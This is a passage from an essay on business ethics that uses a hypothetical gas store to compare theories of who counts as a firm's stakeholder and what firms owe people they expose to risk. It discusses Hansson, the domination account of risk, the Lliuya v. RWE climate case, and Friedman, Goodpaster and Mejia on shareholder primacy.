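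The other reply is that people can count without being stakeholders in their own right. Phillips distinguishes normative legitimacy, which people have if the firm has an obligation of fairness to them, from derivative legitimacy, which they have if they can help or harm the firm and its normative stakeholders. Managers should pay attention to people with derivative legitimacy for the sake of those with normative legitimacy. An activist group that could close the plant would have derivative legitimacy, because the workers' jobs would be at stake. The rival probably would too. Freeman based his 1984 book on power, whereas for Phillips power matters only because of rightful claims.

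In *The Environment as a Stakeholder?*, Phillips and Reichart (2000) make a related argument. They deny that the environment is a stakeholder, but think a firm must still take account of it because the firm's legitimate stakeholders care about it. The same argument could cover the unborn children, since most of the townspeople would care what happened to their own children and grandchildren. It could also cover the villagers, if the townspeople cared about them.

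But the townspeople may not care, and might even prefer a site nearer the border. A villager's protection would then depend on the sympathy of people who could gain from her danger. Orts and Strudler have a similar worry about nature, because they think our duties to it go beyond human interests. The worry is at least as strong for a human being who can say for herself that she doesn't want to breathe toxic gas.

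### Depending on the firm, or having a claim on it

In *Stakeholders and the Moral Responsibilities of Business*, Langtry (1994) counts a person as a stakeholder if the firm's decisions are to a significant extent causally responsible for how well her life goes, or if she has a moral or legal claim on the firm for some independent reason. She does not need to have chosen or given anything. The word "significant" excludes people whom the firm barely affects. The second condition covers people to whom the firm owes something even though it has little influence on their lives, such as a wealthy supplier with an unpaid invoice.

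A firm can cause harm by failing to act, which complicates the causal part of the test. Langtry draws on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré, who discuss a gardener whose flowers die because he did not water them. Many other people also failed to water them, but Hart and Honoré say we single out the gardener because his failure departs from what normally happens, not because he broke a moral duty. We can therefore ask who caused something without first settling who was to blame.

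In the gas store case, industry custom can therefore affect what we call the cause of the deaths. We would readily say that choosing the cheaper design caused them if every other firm used the safer one, but we might blame the corroded valve if no firm did. Even then, the firm would have brought the gas to the town, so it would not escape responsibility just because bad practice was common in its industry.

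A greater difficulty is that the store will probably run for forty years without a major release, in which case it may not significantly affect most people's lives. The townspeople would then be stakeholders only if they had a moral claim. They probably do, as do the villagers and the children. But a rule that makes people stakeholders if they have a moral claim doesn't help a board decide whether the villagers have one.

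Attas's conditions make the problem worse. A person on another continent also has a moral claim that the gas firm should not poison her, so Langtry's test could include the whole world. The natural fix is to count only the claims that a particular decision might violate. The test would then sensibly include the villagers when the board chooses the tanks, but not the person on another continent. The rival has no independent claim against fair competition, but it could still qualify under the causal part of the test if the gas firm's prices largely determined whether the rival survived.

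Langtry's definition of a stakeholder is one of the broadest, but he is rather skeptical of stakeholder theory. He distinguishes it from what he calls "tinged" stockholder theory, on which managers serve the shareholders but moral obligations limit how they may do it. He concludes that stakeholder theorists have not given good enough arguments for going further. So one can agree with him that the villagers are stakeholders and still think that managers should run the firm for its shareholders, as long as they do not endanger villages.

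### The verdicts side by side

None of these writers discusses the gas store, so the verdicts below come from applying their tests to it, and some of those verdicts are debatable.

| Test | Workers | Lender | Townspeople | Foreign village | Unborn children | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarkson: bears a risk because of the firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if future people count | Yes, unless competition is an exception |
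| Orts and Strudler: has an economic stake through taking part or doing business | Yes | Yes | Only those who deal with the firm | No | No | No |
| Attas: has much to lose if the firm fails | Those who are committed or cannot leave | If a default would hurt it badly | Only if they rely on the plant | No | No | No |
| Heugens and van Oosterhout: has a voluntary arrangement for mutual benefit | Yes, if they are autonomous enough | Yes | No | No | No | Not without a deal |
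| Phillips: gives the firm benefits that it accepts | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a community that contributes | No, but perhaps derivatively | No, but perhaps derivatively | Only derivatively |
| Langtry: depends significantly on the firm, or has an independent claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if its survival depends on the firm |

Four of the six tests exclude the village. The town has a stronger case, mainly because Phillips can point to what the townspeople give the firm. But the gas can harm both taxpayers and foreigners, and when the wind blows towards the border, the village is in more danger than the town.

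Clarkson's and Langtry's tests, the two that include the village, also have the most difficulty excluding the rival. Both depend on what a firm does to people, and firms greatly affect their competitors. To include the village but not the rival, Clarkson and Langtry need to separate harms that wrong people from harms that don't. The other tests avoid this problem because they depend on what people have agreed to, contributed or tied up in the firm, but for the same reason they exclude the village.

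### Whether special duties need a relationship at all

Cappelen (2004), in *Two Approaches to Stakeholder Identification*, thinks searching for the right tie may be a mistake. He distinguishes a relationship approach, where a firm has special obligations to people because of a particular relationship with them, from an assignment approach, where it can have such obligations without that relationship.

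Cappelen tests three versions of the relationship approach against the usual list of shareholders, employees, customers, creditors, suppliers and the local community. The voluntarist version bases special obligations only on voluntary agreements. This excludes the local community, because its members often cannot avoid the firm. The mutual benefit version bases special obligations on cooperation to produce something that everyone can share. If this means economic cooperation, it also excludes the local community, since its members need not trade with the firm. It is also unclear why the firm's suppliers should count but not the suppliers' suppliers. If cooperation covers the whole life of a society, as Rawls thought, everyone in the same political jurisdiction may count, but a foreign village still does not.

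The communitarian version bases obligations on belonging to the same social or cultural community. It includes the townspeople and the workers but excludes customers and suppliers who live elsewhere. Whether it includes the village depends on what counts as a community. People on the two sides of a border may share a language, a church and family ties, or they may have been enemies for centuries. It would be strange if the firm had to find out which is true before deciding how carefully to store its gas.

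Cappelen does not treat the mismatch with the usual list of stakeholders as a refutation, because the list itself might be wrong. He is more troubled by how unclear the central ideas are, since the list changes depending on how one interprets "voluntary agreement", "cooperation" or "community".

On the assignment approach, which comes from the philosopher Robert Goodin, we all have the same basic duties to every human being, but we divide up some of them because they are easier to carry out that way. When six parents take thirty children to a museum, they all want every child to come home safely, but they do better if each parent watches five. Each parent has special responsibility for those five because of the arrangement, not because those children matter more. Cappelen suggests that calling people a firm's stakeholders may similarly be a practical way to give the firm responsibility for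 them. The responsibility should go to whoever can best carry it out.

This changes the verdict on the village. The gas firm owns the tanks, knows what is in them and decides who inspects the valves, so it is best placed to prevent a release. It makes no difference whether the people downwind pay taxes to the same government. The same reasoning covers the children who will grow up beside the store, but it covers the rival only if we think that someone has a general duty to protect businesses from cheaper competitors. Other jobs would go to other people, since the town's fire brigade may be better at evacuating streets and the government at deciding how close to the store anyone may build a school.

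The approach also addresses the complaint that relationship tests are unfair. Rich people mostly trade with, work with and live near other rich people. If firms owe special duties only to people connected with them, Cappelen argues, the rich and the poor will each look after their own. The gas firm's lender and shareholders may live in wealthy suburbs, while the village may have no doctor. Cappelen adds that companies should take on more obligations where the government is weak or unwilling to meet its own. That would apply to the village if its government were too timid to complain about the store.

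A defender of relationships can object that being able to help is different from having caused the problem. Suppose a neighbouring oil company employs better safety engineers than the gas firm. The assignment approach might require us to ask the oil company to make the gas store safe, and to ask the gas firm to build the village a clinic if no other organisation nearby had enough money. Perhaps both companies should help. But the villagers would have a different complaint against the firm that endangered them than against one that just failed to help, and a theory based only on who is most able to help has difficulty explaining why.

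Supporters of the assignment approach can answer that it is usually efficient to make people responsible for the dangers they create, because they know most about those dangers and will create fewer if they have to deal with the results. This argument leads to the right verdict on the gas store, and probably in most real cases, but for a slightly wrong reason. The villagers want the firm to fix its tanks because it is the firm that might kill them, not because giving it the job is the most efficient way to divide up humanity's work.

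Attas would have another objection, because he thinks a stakeholder's claim can't be one that people hold against everyone, and on the assignment approach every claim starts out that way. But this may not matter much in practice. All six parents at the museum had some duty to each child, yet if a child goes missing, we first ask the parent who was supposed to be watching her. Once one person has been assigned a duty, the others can reasonably expect that person to do most of what it requires.

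### A failed test or the wrong word

Four of the tests exclude people who might die because of the firm's decision. This alone doesn't show that the tests fail, because their proponents don't think that a firm is free to endanger people who are not stakeholders. Attas says that everyone, insider or outsider, has a right not to be harmed and a right to fair trade. Phillips, like Orts and Strudler, also insists on duties outside stakeholder theory. Even the strict libertarians whom Cappelen discusses, who think that we owe strangers no help, hold that every person has rights to life and health that do not depend on any relationship.

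So the dispute over the village is partly about what "stakeholder" means. A test meant to tell managers for whose benefit to run the firm can leave out the villagers without insulting them. They want the firm to keep the gas contained, and aren't asking it to increase their wealth or offer them a long-term relationship. As with the family downwind, calling them stakeholders could even weaken their protection, if the managers then weighed their lives against the lender's interests.

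The reply that "stakeholder" is simply the wrong name for the people whom the test excludes works only if other duties protect them. A right against harm plainly forbids the firm to gas the village, but it is less clear what the right implies about a store that will probably never leak. If the right forbade only actual harm, the firm could run the store for forty years without a leak, save $40 million and truthfully say that it had violated nobody's rights. Writers who exclude the village therefore owe an account of risk as well as harm, and Attas's phrase "a right against non-harm" is too brief to provide one.

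If a board with a narrow definition asks its staff how the gas store would affect stakeholders, the report will leave out the villagers, even though nobody decided that they did not matter. A firm that uses a narrow test therefore has to keep its full list of the people it could harm and assign someone to read it.

One of Attas's conditions leaves room for a different answer. He says a stakeholder's claim must come from something particular between that person and the firm, and he assumes a right against harm cannot provide it because everyone has that right against everyone. But only this firm would keep enough gas upwind of this village to kill the people in it. That risk is particular to the villagers and the firm, even though the villagers did not agree to it and gave the firm nothing.

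## Whether exposing someone to risk is itself a tie

On one view, the danger from the gas store gives the firm a morally significant relationship with a villager who lives downwind, even without the agreement or cooperation that most relationship tests require. Because the firm is risking her life, it owes her in particular a justification, and showing that the store benefits people in general would not be enough.

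Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that risk connects people. Risk analysts usually multiply the chance of an accident by the harm it would do and compare the result with the total benefits. Hansson objects that this leaves out who is endangering whom. People take, run or impose risks, and it matters morally whether someone seeking a fortune gambles with his own life or somebody else's.

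### Harmless risks and ordinary driving

Suppose the store runs for forty years without a release. The villager never falls ill and may never learn what was in the tanks. It is hard to say what complaint she has.

One reply is that someone exposed to a risk but not harmed has no complaint, because an action is right if it turns out well. Hansson tests this idea with an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. The engineer does nothing, and the bridge holds. If only the outcome matters, she acted rightly, which few people would accept. She also couldn't have used this idea to decide, because she had to choose before she knew the outcome.

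Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss a stock example in which your friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, the gun doesn't fire, and you never find out. Most people think he has wronged you, but philosophers disagree about why. Aaron James appeals to our interest in controlling the dangers we face. Rahul Kumar thinks that a drunk driver wrongs other road users by violating their legitimate expectation that drivers will keep risks within acceptable limits. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a death trap in someone's way, which leaves her fewer safe paths even if she never steps on it. Maria Paola Ferretti also thinks that risks close off options, but she treats this as a loss of freedom rather than of autonomy.

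On Oberdiek's view, the villager loses something on the day the firm fills its tanks, because sleeping at home is no longer a safe option. A sceptic could answer that a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year hardly narrows anyone's choices. That seems to weaken her complaint, but it doesn't show that she has none.

If every exposure to risk wrongs someone, though, nobody is permitted to drive, because even a careful driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian on her route will die. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* describes the common view that a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian is unacceptable, while a 1 in 1 billion chance is acceptable. An obvious solution is to set a threshold between these and say that risks below it violate nobody's rights.

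The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with setting a minimum probability below which a risk violates no one's rights. In the tradition of rights he was discussing, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it would be odd to set a minimum for probability when there is none for the size of a certain harm. Hansson accepts that a small chance of a large harm differs from a small harm, but he thinks a theory of rights can't by itself determine what the minimum probability should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) entry identifies the same gap in theories based on duty.

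Requiring everyone's consent doesn't work either. Each resident could then forbid the others to drive through town or heat their houses with coal, which Hansson says would create "a society of stalemates". He therefore proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. He calls the question of when they do the exemption problem.

### A fair system of risk-taking

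Hansson reaches his answer by testing and revising a rule. His first version permits any risk outweighed by a benefit, no matter who benefits. This would let the gas firm endanger the villagers to enrich its shareholders. His second permits a risk only if the person exposed to it gains more than she loses. This would protect the villagers but also stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey.

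People do gain from a general permission to drive, because they can use it themselves. So Hansson allows people to expose one another to the same risk if each benefits overall. But this rule covers only exchanges of the same risk. Suppose a woman lives beside a paint factory and never buys paint, but takes medicine made in a distant town. A man who lives beside the medicine factory uses the paint. Each bears a small risk from a factory that benefits the other. To permit such exchanges, Hansson widens the rule to cover any social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

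Even this rule would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore also requires fairness. In his final version, one person may expose another to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed.

To meet this criterion, the gas firm would have to show the villagers what they get from the system and why their share is fair. The $1 million a year it saves by choosing the cheaper design helps its case only if the villagers get some of the benefit. The two places might be exchanging risks fairly if the villagers' country had a similar plant upwind of the town, but at present the villagers bear a risk and impose none in return.

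Hansson's criterion also helps with the rival firm, which Clarkson and Langtry found hard to exclude. The gas firm exposes its rival to the risk of losing customers, but the rival does the same to the gas firm, and both can gain from a market that allows competition. The villagers, by contrast, do not expose the firm's directors to toxic gas. So exposure can create a tie without giving every competitor a grievance, although a firm bankrupted by competition might deny that it gained from the system.

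The weak point in Hansson's criterion is the word "system". If it means the whole economy, the firm could tell the villagers that they benefit from fertiliser, medicines and other products of the chemical industry, and that the risk from the gas store comes with those benefits. The villagers could give the good answer that they would have the same fertiliser and medicines if the firm chose the safer design. If "system" means this one store, hardly any dangerous plant would meet the criterion. Hansson calls the criterion preliminary, and it doesn't define the boundaries of a system. It gives the board a condition to meet, but no figure for how much risk is too much.

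### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle on which a person acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea is appealing because we respect people as able to act on reasons when we follow principles they could not reasonably reject. On this view, the villager can complain even if no gas escapes, because the firm may be acting on a principle she could reasonably reject. Small gains to many other people don't remove her objection, because contractualists compare the objections of individuals and do not normally add up small benefits to outweigh one person's grave loss.

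Contractualists disagree about what a person's objection to a risk should rest on. Ex ante contractualists base it on the person's prospects beforehand, so a 1% chance of death counts for much less than a 90% chance. Ex post contractualists base it on what people end up suffering, so someone who will die can object to losing her life, even if nobody yet knows who she is.

One of Hansson's examples shows how much these can differ, though he uses it to criticise a different theory. Gas is leaking inside a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or let the gas out, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying.

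If the managers judge objections by each person's prospects, the repairman's is 900 times as strong as any neighbour's, so they should let the gas out, even though they should then expect about ten deaths. The neighbours have a much stronger case if the managers judge by outcomes. If the neighbours' chances are independent, the probability that they all survive is about 1 in 22,000. A neighbour who dies loses as much as the repairman would, so the repairman's objection is no stronger than hers. If the number of people on each side can break the tie, the managers should send him in.

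Hansson thinks a rational manager could spare the repairman out of fairness to one individual, and many people would agree. But judging by prospects has less attractive results in other cases. Suppose a hazard will kill ten people wherever the firm puts it. Each resident's chance of dying would be 10% in a village of 100 and 1 in 100,000 in a city of a million. Moving the hazard to the city would make every individual's objection very weak without saving anybody. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists would find the implications of the ex ante view very hard to accept, and should judge by outcomes instead.

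Compensation raises a similar problem. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If the firm could justify the risk to each person beforehand, someone who later dies or falls ill has apparently just been unlucky.

Driving is hard to justify on the ex post view. In a large country, somebody will almost certainly die on the roads this year, and her loss is far greater than the inconvenience any one driver would suffer by staying at home. Supporters can correctly reply that a ban on driving would also cause deaths, because ambulances and food lorries need the roads, but this doesn't justify driving for leisure, such as a trip to the beach.

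The gas store is harder for the ex post view to handle than the leaking factory, because it will probably kill nobody, even over forty years. An ex post contractualist has to decide how much weight to give the objections of victims who will probably never exist, and looking at outcomes doesn't settle that.

The ex ante view sets a threshold, though not a fixed number. A risk is too great if the exposed person's objection to bearing it is stronger than anyone else's objection to removing it. Each townsperson has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from the gas each year, since a release would kill about a tenth of the town. If the firm passed the cost of the safer design on to 100,000 customers, each would pay $10 a year. A townsperson could probably object more strongly to the danger than a customer could to the $10. But if a single owner had to pay the whole $1 million, her objection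 might be stronger than any townsperson's. The town's safety would then depend on how many people shared the cost, which would be strange.

### Power over someone else's safety

Maheshwari and Nyholm begin with two real cases in which people put at risk objected partly to how little say they had. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing there. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose family objected that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the test. In March 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that contractors had made them clean rooms without telling them that people with the coronavirus had used the rooms.

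Maheshwari and Nyholm explain this with an idea from republican political philosophy. One person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Similarly, on the domination account, a firm wrongs people if it has unchecked power over how much danger they face, even if no accident ever happens.

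How much one side dominates another depends on how much power each has over the other, how hard it would be for the weaker side to get away, and how well laws or other safeguards control the stronger side. A villager could escape the gas only by moving, and the store might make her house hard to sell. She has no vote in the country that issues the permit, and perhaps no court would hear her case. A townsperson depends on the same valves but can at least oppose the permit. So the firm may dominate the villagers more than the townspeople even when the gas is equally dangerous to both.

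The account also explains why a benevolent firm might not be enough. If the board chose the safer design out of kindness, the villagers would be out of danger, but a later board could reverse the decision without asking them. They need a way to contest the firm's decisions and hold it to account. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore add a condition to Hansson's criterion, that exposing a person to a risk must not involve domination. They doubt that money can make up for domination if the firm keeps its power.

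Driving is a difficult case here too, because drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that ordinary driving may involve some domination, but its benefits often outweigh this. Elsewhere they say that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless ordinary driving involves very little domination. A better reply would be that careful drivers hardly dominate pedestrians at all, which is plausible because drivers need licences, must obey speed limits and answer to the courts if they hurt someone.

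Maheshwari and Nyholm follow the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, which he meant to apply to relations between adults, so it does not easily cover children. They accept that endangering a small child may be wrong for some other reason, such as a failure of care. That other reason would have to explain the firm's tie to the children who will grow up beside the gas store, so domination cannot be the whole basis of a firm's tie to the people it endangers.

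In *Ethical Risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) count anyone who may be affected by how others use an AI system as a stakeholder. They hold decision-makers responsible for imposing risks on people who have no say. These stakeholders have a claim to responsible treatment, but the developer need not run its business for their benefit.

Like Hansson's criterion, the domination account sets no threshold for the size of a risk. If a well-informed town voted to accept a very dangerous plant, the firm might not dominate anyone who had voted for it. A much smaller danger could involve domination if managers imposed it secretly.

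### Dangers with many contributors

It is fairly easy to see whom the gas store endangers and who could make it safe. Climate change is different, because many people and companies add to the danger and none could remove it alone. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her social connection model for such problems, using clothing sweatshops as her main example. Shoppers, fashion brands, factory owners and governments all help sustain the industry, many without breaking any law.

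Young wanted to keep ordinary liability, under which the people who caused a particular harm must answer for it, but she thought that blaming a few culprits tends to excuse everyone else. On her model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust social process shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility concerns the future more than past guilt, and people carry it out by acting together. How much each should do depends on their power to influence the process, their privileges within it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others.

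An energy company would therefore be connected to people on another continent whom climate change endangers, and its power would give it more responsibility than a household. But Young's model sets no minimum contribution below which a contributor has no responsibility. It even gives victims a share, because they have an interest in change. The model is also of limited use to a homeowner who wants to know which company should pay for a flood wall, because a company could act on its responsibility by campaigning for better climate policy and still leave his house unprotected.

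### A house in Peru and a power company in Germany

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, in the Peruvian Andes. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company that had burned coal for decades. He argued that its emissions had helped melt glaciers above Lake Palcacocha, about 25 km away, and raised the risk that a flood from the lake would reach his house.

Lliuya asked RWE to pay only part of the cost of protection, roughly €17,000, in proportion to the company's share of global greenhouse gas emissions since the Industrial Revolution. He first put that share at 0.47% and later at 0.38%, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. The percentage depends on which emissions are counted. *Haftung für globale Emissionen*, by the German parliament's research service, gives 0.38% of industrial carbon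 dioxide emissions or 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions.

His claim rested on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which protects owners against interference with their property. A court in Essen dismissed the claim, and he appealed to the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. The case included a site visit to Peru in 2022 and an expert hearing in March 2025.

On 28 May 2025 the Hamm court held that a large emitter can in principle be liable to someone in Lliuya's position. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) reports that the court found RWE's emissions had already created a current legal relationship between the company and Lliuya. German procedure requires such a relationship so that courts do not spend time on purely theoretical disputes. Although the finding does not make Lliuya a stakeholder in RWE, the court based it on the effects of emissions, without any contract between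 the two sides, and did not require him to live near the power plants.

RWE argued that its share of emissions was too small to matter. The court replied that a contribution must be compared with those of other emitters, and no single emitter accounts for more than 3.6%. It also calculated that an average German's share is 0.0000000628%, far too little for liability. The court held that RWE's permits did not protect it, because the legality of running a power plant does not oblige other people to tolerate the damage it causes. It also found that by the mid-1960s the company could have foreseen the effects of its emissions.

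The distance between the two sides even helped Lliuya on one point, although most relationship tests treat distance as a reason to leave people out. German law sometimes requires neighbours to put up with interference from each other, but the court held that this did not apply to someone so far away. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* adds that RWE could not use its supply duties in Germany to justify interfering with a Peruvian's property. Hansson's reasoning supports the same conclusion, because people who live near a German power station may get electricity or jobs from it, while a farmer in the Andes bears part of the danger without those benefits.

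Lliuya lost on the facts. Court-appointed experts put the chance of floodwater reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. They expected the water to be only a few centimetres deep and too slow to endanger the building. The court held that the probability required for a claim depends on how severe the damage would be, and that this danger was not great enough. Lliuya's side proposed multiplying the probability by between two and four to allow for further warming. The court rejected the method and said the result would still be below 5%, which was too low.

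In Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025), legal scholars Paul Grimm and Jan-Erik Schirmer think the estimate was too narrow. The court's experts excluded rockfalls as a trigger for a flood and relied on past glacier collapses and ice avalanches, although climate scientists expect such triggers to become more likely. Grimm and Schirmer also suggest that a neighbour living closer to the river might have faced a much higher risk. If so, we can infer little from the dismissal about how claims by other people in Huaraz would fare.

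The two sides described the result very differently. RWE (2025) said that the attempt to create a precedent had failed. It argued that the state would contradict itself if it permitted emissions and then made companies pay for them, and warned that people anywhere in the world could bring claims against any German company. Germanwatch's *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025), from an environmental group that supported the lawsuit, presents the judgment as confirmation that major emitters can be liable for climate risks. Lliuya said that "the mountains have won", though he was disappointed that the court had not accepted the danger to his home. EAPIL's report, whose title calls the result "A Relative Defeat", treats Lliuya's defeat in court as only partial.

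RWE is right that it won and owes Lliuya nothing. But in warning about claims against any company, it ignores the court's requirement that a contribution be large compared with others. Germanwatch describes the court's legal reasoning correctly, but that reasoning did not decide the case. *A German Court Goes Green* (2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, stresses that the court's remarks on liability are not binding. The court accepted that a link between RWE's emissions and the danger at the lake could support a claim, but it never examined the scientific evidence for that link because the flood risk was too low.

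Later developments have left the question unsettled. On 23 March 2026, Germany's highest civil court dismissed claims that sought to stop BMW and Mercedes-Benz from selling new combustion-engine cars after October 2030. As Elbert de Jong and Marvin Reiff point out in Verfassungsblog's *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (2026), the claimants argued that the companies' emissions would lead to harsher climate laws that would restrict their freedom, not that emissions had damaged their health or property. A&O Shearman's *Climate policy* describes liability for past emissions as "far from settled" and mentions a pending case in Heidelberg over losses from floods in 2022. Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that a New Zealand law of 24 August 2026 comprehensively rules out civil liability there for harm caused by contributing to climate change.

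The villagers near the gas store could prove who endangers them more easily than Lliuya could, because one firm controls all the gas. But the chance of a major release within 30 years is only about 0.3%, less than a third of the probability that was too low for his claim to succeed. A release could kill them, whereas he faced a few centimetres of water, so a court that followed the Hamm judges should accept a lower probability, though the judges didn't specify how much lower.

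## What the firm owes people who are not its stakeholders

Even if the gas firm's board decides that the townspeople are not stakeholders, the firm must not poison their wells. That duty is a constraint, so the board should not weigh it against profits, however large. In the same way, a builder who could save a week by driving his lorries across a neighbour's garden must get her permission or go round, even if the week is worth more than her roses.

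On the shareholder model, managers give the townspeople's interests no weight for their own sake, so only constraints protect the town. On the stakeholder model, managers weigh the interests of the groups on their list, and constraints protect everyone. Someone who is not on the list could therefore have exactly the same protection under both models. How well they are protected depends on what the constraints are, and defenders of the shareholder model disagree considerably about that.

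### Friedman's limits on profit

The economist Milton Friedman set limits on how a firm may make money, though people often remember him as saying that it owes outsiders nothing. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) describes a corporate executive as an employee of the firm's owners and says the executive should run it as they wish. They will usually want as much money as possible "while conforming to the basic rules of the society", and he counts both law and "ethical custom" among those rules. He adds that firms must compete openly and freely, "without deception or fraud". The gas firm could not, for instance, tell the permit authority that its tanks hold half as much gas as they do.

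The safer design, however, resembles one of Friedman's examples, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the firm's interests justify. This executive is spending other people's money: the shareholders' if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, the employees' if wages fall. Friedman compares this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he thinks is a job for governments. He also doubts that the executive would spend the money well, since knowing how to run a company doesn't make her an expert on social problems or on her company's fair share of the cost of solving them.

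If the law permits the cheaper design, the extra $1 million a year looks like one of these taxes. Friedman would allow the spending if it paid for itself, perhaps by making workers easier to recruit. He would also allow it if one person owned the whole firm, because she would be spending her own money.

But the pollution example considers only the law and the firm's interests, not ethical custom. If ethical custom forbids people to endanger their neighbours to save money, the $1 million is a cost of following the rules, much like paying wages on time. The comparison with a tax works only if the shareholders were entitled to the money. Lecture notes titled *Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews* summarise a similar reply by those two business ethicists, who say that people don't have to be elected to have a duty to act morally. The complaint about unelected executives also applies to the cheaper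 design, since a board that chooses it exposes the town's residents to a danger they never voted for.

Friedman would probably send the townspeople to their legislators. In his ideal market all cooperation is voluntary, but he accepts that people need politics when this isn't possible. This is reasonable advice for the town, but the village across the border has no vote where the firm gets its permit. Ethical custom may not help the villagers much either. If every firm in the industry uses the cheaper design, and few outsiders know enough to object, one could argue that custom allows it.

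### One loyalty or several

Goodpaster (1991), in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis*, explains why it causes trouble to protect the townspeople by having managers owe them the same loyalty they owe the shareholders. He distinguishes stakeholder analysis, in which managers find out whom a decision affects, from stakeholder synthesis, in which they use those findings to decide. Managers can do the analysis thoroughly without caring about any of the people affected.

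In a strategic synthesis, managers consider other groups only because those groups could help or hinder the firm. The gas firm's managers might study the town closely, but only to learn whether it could block the permit. Goodpaster calls this "business without ethics". In a multi-fiduciary synthesis, managers owe every group the kind of loyalty they owe shareholders, and he calls this "ethics without business".

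A fiduciary is supposed to put the people she serves first, so she can't owe everyone the same loyalty. Shareholders invest without a contract that fixes their return, so they have to trust managers to look after their money. If directors owed equal loyalty to the lender, the workers and the town, shareholders would lose the special claim that persuaded them to invest. But if directors are loyal only to shareholders, it is unclear what anyone else can ask of them. *The Stakeholder Paradox*, a guide for managers, quotes Goodpaster's description of ethical concern beyond strategy as "essential, yet in some ways illegitimate".

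He resolves this by denying that every serious duty is a duty of loyalty. In another passage from the guide, he says managers have obligations "not to injure, lie to or cheat" other groups, whether or not this suits the stockholders. Similarly, a lawyer owes loyalty to her client and none to the man her client is suing, but she may not forge evidence against him. Goodpaster calls the people owed these duties stakeholders, but the duties don't depend on the name. A lorry driver asleep in a lay-by near the gas store has the same right not to be injured by the firm.

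Goodpaster's own example is less reassuring. In the 1980s General Motors wanted to replace two old plants in Detroit with a new one, which meant clearing about 500 acres in the Poletown neighbourhood. Goodpaster thought most people would agree that the company had to take the residents' interests seriously, but a company can do that and still demolish people's houses. The duty not to injure people is firmer, though the gas firm could reply that it injures nobody unless the gas escapes.

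### Duties that shareholders cannot hand off

Goodpaster also argues that managers have such duties because they act for shareholders, who cannot expect an agent to behave less responsibly than they must themselves. If a shareholder may not poison the town, he may not hire a manager to do it for him. This argument would protect the townspeople without requiring the firm to be run for their benefit.

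Mejia (2019), in *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, accepts much of this argument but asks which of the shareholders' duties pass to their managers. He distinguishes three versions of shareholder primacy, his name for the shareholder model:

- On minimal versions, managers must at most obey the law and respect a few basic duties, such as keeping contracts and avoiding deception, theft and coercion. Mejia puts Friedman here.
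- On maximal versions, managers have all the moral duties that the shareholders have. Mejia puts Goodpaster here.
- On encompassing versions, managers take on every duty that leaves shareholders no choice, but not every duty that does.

Mejia calls a duty nonelective if, like the duty not to murder, it applies on every occasion and leaves no choice about how to fulfil it. A discretionary duty binds everyone too, but people have some choice about when and how to fulfil it. Someone who spends an afternoon with friends instead of volunteering has not failed in her duty to help people in need.

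According to Mejia, a manager works out what she must do by asking what the shareholders would want if they ran the business themselves, knew what she knows, and did what morality requires. The actual shareholders' wishes don't settle the question, since they might want to cheat. A duty passes to the manager if it would bind these moral shareholders as shareholders and they would want her to carry it out for them.

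Charity usually fails the second condition. People express something of themselves in choosing whom to help, and they can afford different amounts. One shareholder in the gas firm may be rich enough to owe a great deal to charity, while another may be a pensioner who needs her dividends to pay the rent. The manager can't give on behalf of both, so she should pay out the profits and let each decide. Mejia makes exceptions for giving that increases profits and for giving that shareholders have agreed to, as at the retailer Target, which gives away 5% of its profits.

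Nonelective duties don't raise this problem because every shareholder has to fulfil them in roughly the same way. Shareholders also hire managers because thousands of investors can't run a business together, and it would make no sense for them to take turns inspecting the valves.

Mejia's main example against the minimal version is Texaco's oil extraction in Ecuador, which he takes from the business ethicist Denis Arnold. Villagers reported cattle with rotted stomachs, ruined crops and lakes without fish, and the water many communities drank contained high levels of carcinogens. According to Arnold, Texaco had complied with the law, kept its contracts and avoided deception, theft and coercion. It had therefore met all the minimal version's requirements, but Mejia thinks no moral shareholder would feel entitled to profits made this way. He adds that if a law is missing only because of corruption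 or because it would be hard to administer, managers should still respect the duty it would have enforced, which could matter a great deal to the village near the gas store.

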